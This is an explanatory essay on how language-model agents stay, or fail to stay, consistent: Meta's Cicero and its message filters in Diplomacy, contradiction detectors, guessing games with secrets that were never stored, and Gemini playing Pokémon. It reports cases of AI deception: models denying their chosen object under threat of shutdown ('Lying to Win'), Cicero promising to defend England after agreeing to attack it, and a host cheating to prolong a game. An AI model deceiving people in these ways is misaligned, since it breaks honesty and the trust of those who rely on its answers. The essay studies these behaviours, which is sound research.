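Suppose Cicero plans to attack Serbia, and the model gives those orders a probability of 40%. If a draft message promises to stay out of Serbia, the probability might fall to 15%. Cicero would reject that draft, since a fall of just over half a percentage point was enough for rejection.

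The researchers tested the check on 1,013 messages, of which experts had marked only 20 as contradicting the plan. It caught 13 of these (65%). With so few examples, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The researchers had also used these messages to set the threshold. The check rejected 24% of the other messages, or about 238, so only about 5% of its rejections were real contradictions. (Bakhtin and colleagues give the 24% as a share of all messages, which makes almost no difference.) In tournament games, it rejected 19% of drafts.

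Many of the false alarms may have done little harm. An expert reviewed five games between copies of Cicero and found that most of the rejected messages did not clearly contradict the plan, but described them as either bad dialogue or "generic waffle".

The check covered only Cicero's own orders for the current turn, so it did not cover the Venice messages, in which Cicero suggested a move for Italy and later objected to it. The check might also have missed the impossible bounce in Sevastopol. If Cicero planned to move there, proposing a bounce would have made that move seem more likely, and the draft would have passed.

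The value filter was meant to stop Cicero from revealing plans that an opponent could exploit. For each of eight drafts, the planner predicted how the recipient would respond and calculated the expected score of Cicero's planned orders. If the best and worst drafts differed by at least 0.7 percentage points in expected score, Cicero discarded the bottom three and picked one of the other five at random. The researchers set the filter's limits so that it would act about 15% of the time.

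Diplomacy experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 situations. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time. This is better than the 50% expected by chance, but it measures the quality of play rather than accuracy.

Finally, Cicero used a blocklist of about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone", "previous game" and "internet", to reduce hallucinations about matters outside the current game. The list rejected 0.8% of the 1,330 drafts. It could catch only wording that someone had thought to include, and a message about an invented phone call might contain none of those three examples. A separate list blocked offensive language. Ordinary toxicity detectors were unsuitable because a message like "Let's attack France" is normal in Diplomacy.

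### Could the filters catch a denial?

To recognise a denial, a filter has to find the earlier statement, confirm that the same player made it and work out that the two messages cannot both be true. According to a table in the supplement, 15 of the 16 classifiers received earlier messages, and the other received only the board, recent orders and the intent.

Two of the fifteen classifiers received the messages without the speakers' names, which makes it hard to tell Cicero's promises from its opponents'. Four classifiers had an input limit of 512 tokens, and the rest had the same 2,048-token limit as the dialogue model, so an old promise could fall outside their input, as it could for the dialogue model.

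The training data was a more basic problem. None of the methods for making bad messages deliberately contradicted something the same player had said earlier. Some would have done so by accident, for example when the gap-filling model changed "I will" to "I won't" after the player had made a promise, and the classifiers may have learned something from these cases. But they learned to separate human messages from altered ones, and the human messages included those of players who lied about their promises. A fluent denial in the style of a human liar would therefore resemble a good message.

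Only one filter was built to compare a draft directly with Cicero's earlier messages. It rejected exact copies of messages that Cicero had already sent that turn, which made up 3.8% of the sample. Cicero could still contradict an earlier message or repeat a false claim in different words.

Brown and colleagues present the Venice conversation as the kind of mistake their filters were supposed to catch. The classifiers had enough information to catch it, since the first suggestion was recent, but they had not been trained on this task.

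### Comparing a speaker's statements

A more direct method already existed when Meta built Cicero. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, collected 17,713 conversations in which people had deliberately written a final message that contradicted an earlier one. They used these to train two kinds of detector. One read the whole conversation as a single text. The other compared the last message, uₙ, separately with each earlier message uᵢ by the same speaker and took the highest probability of a contradiction:

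P(contradiction) = maxᵢ f(uᵢ, uₙ)

On new conversations of the same kind, the detector that read everything at once was slightly more accurate than the one that compared pairs, at 97% against 93%. On conversations between people and chatbots, it was less accurate, at 70% against 85%. The researchers then removed every contradiction by deleting the earlier statements that the last message had contradicted. The whole-conversation detector was right in only 34% of these cases, and the pairwise detector in 78%. The whole-conversation detector had apparently learned what contradictory messages tend to sound like, without checking what they contradicted. Cicero's classifiers also read their input as a single text, so they may have had the same weakness.

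Comparing pairs can also fail when a message depends on an earlier one. If Italy asks "Will you stay out of Trieste?" and Austria answers "Yes", the detector would need Italy's question to recognize Austria's answer as a promise.

False alarms were also a problem. In ordinary chatbot conversations, where about 4% of the bots' messages were contradictions, the best detector caught 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictions. Nie and colleagues also used it to choose among 40 possible replies by a chatbot. Contradictions fell from 29% to 1% according to the detector, but from 32% to 26% according to human judges. Most of the remaining contradictions were ones the detector could not recognise, so a filter's own score is a poor measure of how well it works.

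### Newer detectors

More recent detectors use large language models that need no special training for the task. In *VISTA* (2025), for example, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues have a model split each message into separate claims and compare them with claims stored from earlier turns. They tested this method on 500 conversations, half of which contained a contradiction.

With OpenAI's GPT-5, this method caught only 15% of the contradictions. When the researchers also gave the model the full conversation, it caught 86%, with a precision of 86%. They explain the difference with an example of two claims, one that a speaker's brother lives out of town and the other that the speaker's brother lives in the city. Taken alone, the claims could be about two brothers, but the conversation shows that they are about the same one.

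Asking GPT-5 to judge the whole conversation worked slightly better still, with a recall of 87% and a precision of 92%. The stored claims were more useful for weaker models. DeepSeek's recall fell from 61% to 34% without them. A list of Cicero's promises might have helped its small classifiers in the same way.

The GPT-5 judge's high precision depends on half of the conversations containing a contradiction. In Nie and colleagues' chatbot data, only 4.3% of messages were contradictions. With that share and the same error rates, the judge would catch about 37 of the 43 contradictions in 1,000 messages and wrongly flag about 77 other messages. Its precision would be about one third, close to the estimate for Cicero's nonsense classifiers.

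Checking each alarm a second time can reduce false alarms. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as narrators of interactive stories. A separate model kept a list of the facts established so far, compared each new passage with it, and ended the story only after confirming a conflict. Cicero required less evidence to reject a message, since an objection from one of its 16 classifiers was enough. The difference makes sense because Cicero only had to write another draft after a false alarm, whereas in this test a false alarm would have counted as a failure by the narrator.

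The player in these stories was a program that tried to cause contradictions, such as by rushing ahead in the plot. The best narrator, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a confirmed conflict in only 42% of stories. Better models have appeared since, but the result shows that a fluent writer can still be inconsistent when another player is trying to cause contradictions.

*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) relies less on a model's judgement. A language model turns each message into simple statements, such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism", and fixed rules then look for negations, opposites and different numbers. The advantage is that each alarm identifies the two conflicting statements and the rule they broke. In the paper's test, the method's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 80%, compared with 60% for GPT-4o with the full conversation. But the test had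 only six conversations, which the researchers wrote to trigger particular rules, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform in a real game.

Their system also ignores an earlier statement when the user has explicitly asked to change it. A detector for Diplomacy would need a similar exception, because players often change their plans, and announcing a change is not a contradiction. In the Venice conversation, Cicero objected to the move without acknowledging that it had suggested it. A useful detector would have to flag that message but allow one that began "I know I suggested Venice, but".

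A reversal is not always a strict contradiction. *TWIST* (2026), a proposed test for systems with long-term memory, gives the example of a woman who says she would never move back to Europe and, 13 conversations later, has started applying for jobs in Stockholm. Both statements can be true, since she may have changed her mind. The test requires a system to notice the tension unprompted and cite both statements, and it penalises false alarms. *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) covers related cases where a user's new request conflicts with an earlier requirement without any sign that the user meant to change it.

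Comparing an agent's statements with each other also cannot detect when its actions break a commitment. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) studied this with 816 scheduling, seating and logic puzzles that added new conditions each turn. The system kept a list of the conditions it had accepted, and a logic program checked both whether the list was consistent and whether the model's answer obeyed it. When either check failed, the model received a description of the problem and up to two more attempts.

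This feedback improved accuracy by 2 to 15 percentage points over the best alternative for each model. In 98% to 100% of the remaining errors, the list of conditions was consistent but the answer broke one of them. For example, a model might accept that Bob is unavailable on Tuesday and then schedule him for Tuesday. In Diplomacy, the corresponding check would compare Cicero's final orders with a list of its promises. Cicero's intent check instead compared each new message with its current plan, so it could not detect a promise that Cicero broke by changing its plan later.

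## What Cicero's human opponents made of its errors

Some of Cicero's nonsensical messages got past its filters and reached its opponents, at an estimated seven or eight per game, or around 300 across Meta's 40 league games. During those games, no opponent wrote anything suggesting they thought Cicero was a program. In a later study, players who had been told in advance that there would be bots in the game marked Cicero's messages as lies twice as often as messages from other people, even though Cicero seems to have broken fewer promises than the human players did.

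### Players who did not know about Cicero

The website webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some types of game include AI players. But Meta did not tell Cicero's 82 opponents that they were playing with an AI, and the players could not see each other's usernames. Bakhtin and colleagues say they kept this secret because they wanted to find out whether Cicero could pass as a person and because they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In their earlier experiments with a version of Diplomacy without messages, several players said they had tried to identify the bot so that they could attack it. Meta told all the participants about Cicero afterwards and asked permission before publishing their conversations.

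The only recorded suspicion came after a game, when a player mentioned in the chat that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot. The other players in the league did not follow this up.

The silence during games does not rule out suspicion, because a player who suspects that France is a bot has no reason to tell France and may prefer to attack it without saying why. Players' expectations probably also made them less suspicious. The league games ended in October 2022, about seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people would have expected a program to chat fluently about the defence of Trieste.

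Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that players failed to recognize Cicero as an AI from its mistakes because they were short of time and because people occasionally make similar mistakes.

With six opponents and five minutes per turn, a player had at most 50 seconds for each conversation, including the time needed to choose orders, so ignoring a strange proposal was easier than asking about it. On Reddit, a regular online player called AnArgumentativeFool asked Meta's team whether they would test Cicero in games with 24-hour turns. The team replied that this had been their original plan, but a single game could take months. They added that people in slower games write longer messages and would have more time to question the bot's mistakes, which could lead it to make more. Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, also pointed out that a player who answers within five minutes at any time of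 day or night would not seem human.

Outside commentators also thought the format helped Cicero. *On the Diplomacy AI*, an essay by someone who has played the game online, argues that the messages contained so little detail that a language model could write them without being identified. An essay in *Communications of the ACM* says that five-minute turns favour computers, presumably because they leave less time for dialogue.

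Some evidence supports the other explanation, that people make similar mistakes. In the later study, a human player was asked to keep Burgundy clear. The player answered "Yes, we can do that", marked the message as truthful, and then moved into Burgundy. Another wrote that they were holding London, also marked the message as truthful, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. These messages look much like Cicero's reversal over Venice. An opponent who receives one can attribute it to carelessness, a change of mind or deceit without suspecting a bot.

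The opponents' skill may also have mattered, since a beginner is less likely to notice that a proposal is impossible. Specialist-Regret241, a Reddit user who reports doing better than Cicero twice and losing to it once, thought the league's players varied widely in skill but included few top players. Meta's team also said the league included new and experienced players.

### The report that players thought Cicero was drunk

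In the October 2023 issue of WIRED, the journalist Virginia Heffernan reported that Cicero proposed illegal moves and denied what it had just said, and that its opponents got angry and thought it was drunk. She names no witness, so the account is hard to check.

Heffernan's account is compatible with Meta's, because a player who thinks an opponent is drunk still thinks the opponent is a person. It may also explain how Cicero could send so much nonsense without players suspecting a bot. Drunkenness would account for muddled plans, forgotten promises and stubbornness, and players could naturally suspect it of a stranger in an evening online game.

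The illegal moves must have been proposals in messages, since the planner gave Cicero only legal orders. The denials are plausible given how the dialogue model worked, but Meta's paper and supplement include no clear example of a denial. Heffernan's account may also describe test games from before the league, when Meta was still developing the filters.

The anger is also plausible because Meta's own team expected people to react badly to a bot that wrote too much nonsense. When asked about a version of Cicero whose messages did not depend on its plans, the team replied from its Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, that it had never tried one on people. The team thought this version would frustrate players, who would then be unlikely to cooperate with it and would quickly recognise it as an AI. This is only a prediction, but the team had read many of Cicero's unfiltered messages.

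The report is therefore best treated as a plausible anecdote. It says nothing about how many players reacted this way, or how often.

### Players who knew there were bots

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games of Diplomacy, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero playing the remaining countries. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. People filled 69 of the 168 places, and some played more than once. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in Meta's league.

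The researchers told the players beforehand that they would face a computer and asked them to guess which opponents were bots. They scored the guesses with an F-score:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall here is the share of the Cicero players that a person identified, and precision is the share of that person's "bot" guesses that were right. The average score was 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 by the end of the game. First-time opponents of Cicero reached 0.77, and those who had played it before did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably, though not perfectly, identify Cicero, and that it can no longer pass as human once players know that such bots exist.

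But a score of 0.81 is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the players were bots. In a typical game with three people, each person had six opponents, four of them Cicero. Calling all six bots would give a recall of 100%, a precision of 67% and an F-score of 0.80. The players did not know how many bots there were, so they may have reached their score by good judgement, but they may also have become readier to call opponents bots as the game went on. The paper does not give the share of human opponents wrongly called bots, which would help to settle this.

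The players were not very confident that they could identify the AIs. In a survey with 42 responses, 29% agreed that they could identify all of them, and 33% disagreed.

It is also unclear how much Cicero's errors helped people to identify it. The paper does not report which clues players used, and they could have noticed its speed, style or strength of play instead. The warning alone cannot explain the difference from Meta's league, because players in the later study also had twice as much time per turn, faced more than one bot and had to guess who was a bot.

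### Accusations, lies and broken promises

Players also marked each message they sent as "truth", "lie" or "neutral", and each message they received as "truth" or "lie". Under their instructions, deception included making a false promise, hedging about an alliance and lying about a third player.

Separately, the researchers used a program to detect broken commitments. It converted each message into a structured description of the moves it mentioned and checked whether the sender's final orders included the promised moves. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counted as a promise.

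| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient marked as a lie | Sender marked as a lie | Detected broken commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 14.4% | – | 0.76% |
| Person to a person | 2,276 | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | – | 5.3% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | – | – | 0.57% |

People accused Cicero of lying at twice the rate they accused each other, but by the program's count, Cicero broke promises to people about half as often as people broke promises to each other.

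The program was not very accurate. The researchers compared its results with expert judgements of 4,792 messages. It flagged 39 messages, of which the experts considered 20 to be lies, and it missed another 8 that they considered lies. Its precision was 51% and its recall was 71%. With only 28 lies in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be from about 53% to 85%.

Some of the program's mistakes resembled Cicero's. In one conversation, Turkey offered to join in if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest. Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". The program interpreted this as a promise to move to Serbia, which was impossible, and recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not go there. It also misread short answers such as "Sure". It could not detect a false promise of alliance, because an alliance is not a move. It also looked back only one message, so it missed agreements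 that developed over a longer conversation.

If the program was equally accurate for people and for Cicero, these mistakes would change the rates in the table but not their order. But vague promises of friendship are harder for the program to catch than promises about particular moves, and Wongkamjan and colleagues describe Cicero's communication as more transactional than that of top human players, who rely more on building alliances. The program may therefore have missed more deception by people than by Cicero. Correcting for this would further widen the gap between the accusations and the broken promises.

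### How well people recognised lies

The players' accusations are a poor guide to who was lying. In messages between people, senders marked 45 messages as lies and recipients made 162 accusations, but only 5 of the accusations were about messages the sender had marked. If the 162 accusations had been random, about 3 would have been right.

Experts also reviewed 1,868 messages that people had received in four of the games. The recipients had marked 289 of these as lies, and the experts agreed about only 5. The recipients had accepted another 7 messages as true that the experts thought were lies.

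This doesn't prove that 284 of the accusations were false, because the experts could also miss lies. When they reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent, they recognised only 3 of the 75 that the senders themselves had marked as lies. Even an expert at the game can easily miss a lie without knowing what the message's author was thinking. The program's recall of 0.71 has the same weakness, since it counts only lies that the experts recognised.

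The 14.4% figure is therefore better evidence that people distrusted Cicero than that it lied to them.

### Did players mistake errors for lies?

One explanation for this distrust is that players mistook Cicero's nonsense for deceit. An opponent who argues for an impossible bounce, or objects to a move they suggested a minute earlier, may seem to have a hidden motive.

Cicero probably sent enough nonsense that it could explain why people accused it of lying more often than they accused each other. People marked 7.3 percentage points more of Cicero's messages as lies than of other people's, or about 510 extra accusations. Meta's test data suggest that 6% to 12% of the messages that passed Cicero's filters were nonsense, which would mean people in this study received roughly 420 to 840 nonsensical messages from it. If they marked most of these as lies, that could account for nearly all of the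 extra accusations.

Wongkamjan and colleagues did not label which messages were nonsensical, so nobody knows whether those were the ones that people marked as lies. The form also gave players no way to say that a message was a mistake. Someone who received an impossible proposal and knew it was a bot's error still had to choose between "truth" and "lie". Players may therefore have marked some errors as lies without believing that Cicero was trying to deceive them.

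Even if Cicero had made no errors, knowing that bots were playing could also have produced the gap, since people may trust a message less when they think a program wrote it. The researchers could look for this by checking whether players accused an opponent more often after deciding it was a bot. But if players identified bots by their strange messages, this pattern would fit both explanations.

Another possibility is that people distrusted Cicero because it was beating them. A player who is losing territory to a neighbour has good reason to doubt what the neighbour says. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres as Austria and 6.9 as Turkey, while people playing those powers averaged 1.0 and 1.1.

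Goff gives a related explanation in VICE's *Meta's board gaming AI learned not to lie*. Cicero would usually answer honestly when another player asked about its plans, even when it was about to attack that player. But Goff thinks people don't trust anything an attacker tells them about its moves. They suspect a lie, then a double bluff, and so on. If so, some of the accusations may have been about messages that were sensible and true.

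According to *On the Diplomacy AI*, people tend to write at length to players they want as allies and briefly to those they are about to attack, so a player whose ally suddenly sends shorter messages should expect a betrayal. Cicero sometimes sent a series of short, dull messages because it imitated its own earlier ones. An opponent could have taken these as a sign of betrayal even if they contained nothing false.

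The broken-commitment figures are evidence against the explanation that people accused Cicero because it broke more promises. The program detected 53 broken commitments in Cicero's messages to people. Even if people had noticed and marked all of them, they would account for only about 5% of the 1,005 accusations those people made. The data do not show how many of the rest came from errors, suspicion of bots or resentment at losing.

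A better test would use the messages the researchers have already collected. Experts could label the nonsensical ones without knowing who wrote each message or how the recipient had marked it. The researchers could then compare accusations against nonsensical and sensible messages from the same Cicero player in the same turn, when the score and the player's suspicions would be about the same. A new study could also add "mistake" to the form.

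### How people treated Cicero

People also admitted to lying more often to Cicero than to each other, in 5.3% of their messages to Cicero and 2.0% of their messages to other people, a difference of less than three times. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the rates as 3.7% and 0.6%, which suggest a sixfold difference because they divided both counts of lies by all the messages people sent, and people sent more than twice as many to Cicero as to each other.

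The researchers suggest that people lied more to Cicero because they believed it did not hold grudges. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024), a University of Southern California article about the study, reports that people lied more once they recognised Cicero as an AI. The published totals do not separate messages sent before and after a player recognised it, so they cannot confirm this. People may also have lied to Cicero because it was winning, as players often turn against the leader.

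Commentators had predicted that people would take advantage of Cicero if they knew it was an AI. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* argues that Cicero's honesty would be easy to exploit, and *On the Diplomacy AI* suggests asking it about its plans every turn. In the 24 games, however, people had little success persuading Cicero. To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's intended moves before the negotiation and counted a suggestion as successful if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it. People's suggestions succeeded 21.1% of the time with other people but only 8.6% of the time with Cicero. This fits Cicero's design, since its planner rejected moves it predicted would be bad for Cicero, however well an opponent argued for them.

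Cicero was also bad at persuading people. Its suggestions to human players succeeded only 10.9% of the time, about half as often as suggestions from other people. Its errors may be the reason, since a player who has received one impossible proposal may not look closely at the next. The reason could equally be that players knew it was a bot, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

Despite this, Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. The figure somewhat exaggerates its advantage, because Cicero filled 59% of the places and would have won about 14 games if every player had had an equal chance. It did clearly better than that, even though its opponents knew about the bots, distrusted many of its messages and lied to it more.

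### What experts and players thought of its messages

Jonathan May, who worked on the 2024 study, called Cicero's messages "garbage" when followed over a whole game. According to Lee, May thinks Cicero repeated things that Diplomacy players had said before and that its messages did not reflect what it was doing. The second criticism is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that Cicero broke fewer specific promises than people did. It may be fairer as a criticism of Cicero's other messages, such as explanations and talk of long-term alliances, which Cicero's planner did not control and the program could not check.

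Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation by computers, called the research impressive but thought that Cicero was "saying a lot of crap". USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022) explains that he based this on experts' ratings, in which about 10% of Cicero's messages were inconsistent with its plan or the state of the game. The experts rated unfiltered messages, so their ratings do not show how much nonsense opponents saw. In the same article, Zhou Yu, who studies dialogue systems, noted that Cicero sometimes wrote things that did not follow from the conversation. Gratch also questioned how much the messages had contributed to Cicero's success, and later games between copies of Cicero gave good reason for that doubt.

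Goff's view was much more favourable. In the Reddit discussion, where the team wrote as MetaAI_Official, Goff said that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because its messages reflected its plans when it sent them and the plans changed later. Unlike the opponents, the team could see Cicero's plans alongside its messages. But Cicero's promise to defend England, made after it had agreed with Germany to attack, does not fit Goff's account. Opponents also cannot tell an honest change of plan from a lie.

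Meta claimed in its announcement that people often preferred working with Cicero to working with other human players. In the 2024 survey, however, only 17% of players agreed that the AI players communicated transparently, while 45% agreed that human players did. About half said they could not make plans with the AIs, and only 14% said they enjoyed talking with them. Both accounts could be true, because Meta's players thought they were working with a person.

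## Guessing games and Pokémon: a secret never stored and a false note kept

Cicero contradicted messages that the other players could still read. In a guessing game, the host must stay consistent with a secret, such as a word or number, that it has to keep out of the conversation. A language model may claim to have picked one without doing so, and its answers can start to conflict after a few turns. Agents in long video games do keep notes, but a false note can misdirect them for hours.

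### A choice that was never made

Suppose a player asks a model to think of a number and it replies "Done". On the next turn, the model receives the request, its reply and the player's first question, none of which contains a number. The computer may keep some of the model's intermediate calculations to save time, but Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that these calculations follow entirely from the text and the model's fixed weights. They therefore cannot record a choice that the text leaves open.

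Shkolnikov (2026) tested this in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run then had the same transcript, so no two runs could contain different choices. When asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. But when the context included a line stating the secret choice, they assigned that choice about 99.9% of the answer probability. The models could recall a choice stated in their context, but the instruction to choose secretly did not add one to it.

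This invented game of twenty questions shows how the answers can go wrong. The host has to pick one of five objects.

| Question | Answer | Objects still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (start of the game) | – | banana, lemon, strawberry, canary, fire engine |
| Is it a fruit? | Yes | banana, lemon, strawberry |
| Is it yellow? | Yes | banana, lemon |
| Does it taste sour? | No | banana |
| Do people peel it before eating it? | No | none |

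Any three of these answers fit one of the objects. Without the answer about peeling, the secret object could be the banana, and without the one about sourness, it could be the lemon. Only the four together are impossible, so a detector that compares statements in pairs, like the one Nie and colleagues built, would miss the contradiction.

A host who had chosen the banana would only need to compare each question with that object, but one who hasn't chosen anything has to check every new answer against all the earlier ones, which gets harder as the game goes on.

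Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a proof that such a host cannot do the job properly. After the first answer above, the secret s could be the banana or the strawberry. The correct reply to "Is it yellow?" depends on which it is. But a model that sees only the public conversation H and the question x draws its reply y from

P(y | H, x)

which does not contain s. The probabilities are therefore the same for both secrets, and the model cannot be certain to answer correctly in both cases unless the conversation has already given the secret away.

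The proof assumes that the secret can vary from game to game. A model that always picked the same word could stay consistent without storing it, because it would pick it again every turn. Models do favour certain words, and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, chose "planet" especially often in Hangman, but these preferences were too weak to keep the models consistent.

A host with no stored secret can still avoid contradicting itself. Before each reply, it could pick a random object that fits all its earlier answers and reply as if that were the secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag show that a player could not tell this host from an honest one by the results. This is hard for a model because it has to solve the whole puzzle again for every reply.

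### Looking for the missing number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of a fixed choice in 17 models. They gave each model a scripted conversation in which it had already claimed to be thinking of a number from 1 to 10, then asked whether the number was i. They repeated this 200 times for each value of i. If the model always has exactly one number in mind and answers honestly, the shares of "yes" answers should satisfy

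P(yes | 1) + P(yes | 2) + … + P(yes | 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they answered "no" to almost everything. "No" is a sensible guess about any single number, but it cannot be right for all ten.

A sum near 1 is poor evidence that a model has made a fixed choice, although a sum far from 1 is good evidence that it hasn't. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, but its sum was 2.18 when the numbers went from 1 to 3, and 0.08 when they went from 1 to 20. At a setting that made its choice of tokens less random, the sum was 0.985, but only because the model strongly favoured 7, saying yes to it about 90% of the time and rarely to any other number.

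In a longer test, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight, density or hardness with other objects. A model contradicted itself if, for example, its answers made the object heavier than an elephant but lighter than a cat. GPT-4o answered all the questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of 200 games, and GPT-4o mini never did.

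A control experiment gives only limited support to Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the main problem was keeping the object in memory. When they told GPT-4o at every step what its object was, it still finished only 21% of games without a contradiction. Adding the correct rankings of the objects raised this to 27.5%. If every question carried the same risk of a contradiction, the two measures together reduced that risk from about 0.8% to 0.5% per question. Most of the contradictions would then have come from something other than a forgotten object, such as poor comparisons.

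The researchers also tried a mathematical magic trick. They told the model to think of four numbers, then described a series of steps for copying, moving and removing them. The last remaining number should match one set aside earlier. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 4 of 150 attempts, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, succeeded in all 150. R1 could have succeeded without remembering four numbers, because all the steps were in its context when the final question came, so it could pick numbers then and work through the trick from the beginning.

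### Private notes for Hangman

A more practical remedy is to give the agent somewhere to write its secret. Baldelli and colleagues tested this in Hangman, where the agent picks a word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, they made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the agent to reveal its word. In the others, they named five words that fitted the letters so far, including the one it had revealed, and asked whether each was the secret word. The agent passed if it confirmed only its own word and had not already given it away.

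They played 50 games with each combination of model and memory. The results below for agents with notes come from the version that rewrote the whole note at each update.

| What the agent could use | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes, updated when the model chose to | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
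| Private notes, updated after every reply | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The notes contained the secret word, the guessed letters and the number of lives left, usually in under 100 tokens. Keeping all the earlier reasoning took about ten times as much space. Updating the notes automatically required an extra call to the model each turn, but it worked better than letting the model decide when to write something down.

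Four existing memory systems scored between 0% and 14%, no better than the plain conversation. They were designed to store and retrieve what had come up in the conversation. One recorded that the player wanted to guess the letter "h", for example, but not the word the agent was supposed to have chosen.

Without notes, GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, including the word it had revealed in another copy, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several. The 20B model's denials are what one would expect if it had no word, since any particular guess would then probably be wrong, though a player might take them for lies.

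The notes worked less reliably when the agent played a patient with a secret illness and a medical student asked about symptoms. With automatic updates, GPT-OSS 120B passed 96% of the time, but Qwen3 235B passed only 56% and Qwen3 32B only 18%. The test also does not measure whether the agent's earlier answers were correct, so an agent that remembered "planet" could pass even if it had put the "t" in the wrong place.

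A model can falsely deny its choice even when that choice is stored in the conversation. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models play twenty questions and write their chosen object in every reply. They then copied the conversation and asked about a different object in each copy. Under neutral instructions, none of the three models denied every possible object. When the prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen3 235B denied them all in 42% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 27%, while GPT-4o never did.

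Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception. The choice was in the context and the denials appeared mainly under threat, so a missing memory cannot easily explain them. But each copy included a question about only one object, so a model could have switched to a different object after seeing the question. Switching would still break the rules, but it is not quite the same as denying a choice the model still held.

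### When the hidden reasoning disappears

Many current models reason privately before they answer, and could choose a secret as they do. But if the software discards this reasoning after each turn, the secret is lost. Baldelli and colleagues saw this when they played Hangman with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Its reasoning summary for the first turn gave the secret word as "GALAXY". When they asked whether the word contained an A, the new summary gave it as "JUNGLE", and Gemini answered no. The visible conversation contained no contradiction, because the player had seen only six blanks.

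According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI lets developers pass a model's reasoning on to later turns, and newer Claude models keep it by default. This helps only if the model wrote its secret in its reasoning. It is also unclear what consumer voice products keep.

Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, the host says how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 possible numbers, few enough for a program to check which ones fit all the answers so far.

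ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number in all five games, but between the fourth and seventh turns of each game, its answers reached a point where no number could fit them all. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The player guessed 73685, and ChatGPT replied that only two digits were in the right place. In four games, it named a number when asked at the end, and each time the number contradicted at least four of its earlier answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten the number.

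Five games on one account are a small sample. The guesses also reached ChatGPT through a loudspeaker, although the experimenter noticed no misheard digits. The researchers' simulations show why the failures came so quickly. A host that ignored its earlier answers contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games. A host that took them into account on 95% of turns still contradicted itself by then in 12% of games.

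They propose letting ordinary software choose the number, store it outside the conversation and score the guesses, while the model only announces the results. The model then doesn't have to remember the number, and it can't score a guess wrongly, as it still could with private notes. Before the first guess, the software also publishes a code computed from the number and some random data. The code does not reveal the number, but the player can use it at the end to check that the number never changed.

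This check matters because a host can cheat without contradicting itself. In the simulations, a host that always gave the answer that left the most candidate numbers made games 41% longer. Kocakir and Ugurdag have not yet compared games with and without their remedy.

### The tea that did not exist

Long video games require an agent to remember far more than a secret word. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue, an adventure game in which the player trains creatures and fights battles. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the harness and streamed the runs online. Gemini finished the game in 813 hours on its first run and 406.5 hours on its second.

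The harness gave Gemini a screenshot and a text description of the game based on data from the game's memory. Every 100 turns, it replaced the detailed record of Gemini's actions with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it compressed the summaries further. Gemini also kept a list of goals.

In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in the original. Gemini confused the versions and spent many hours looking for the Tea or trying to give it to the guard.

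The game corrects many momentary errors. If an agent thinks a path is clear and walks into a wall, the next description of the game shows that it has not moved. A false goal is harder to correct. Each time the agent reads "find the tea", it has a reason to keep searching, and not finding any may only suggest that it has looked in the wrong place. The goal can then pass into the next summary, after the harness has deleted the turns in which the mistake first appeared. Summaries of the discussion in Werewolf can pass on errors in the same way.

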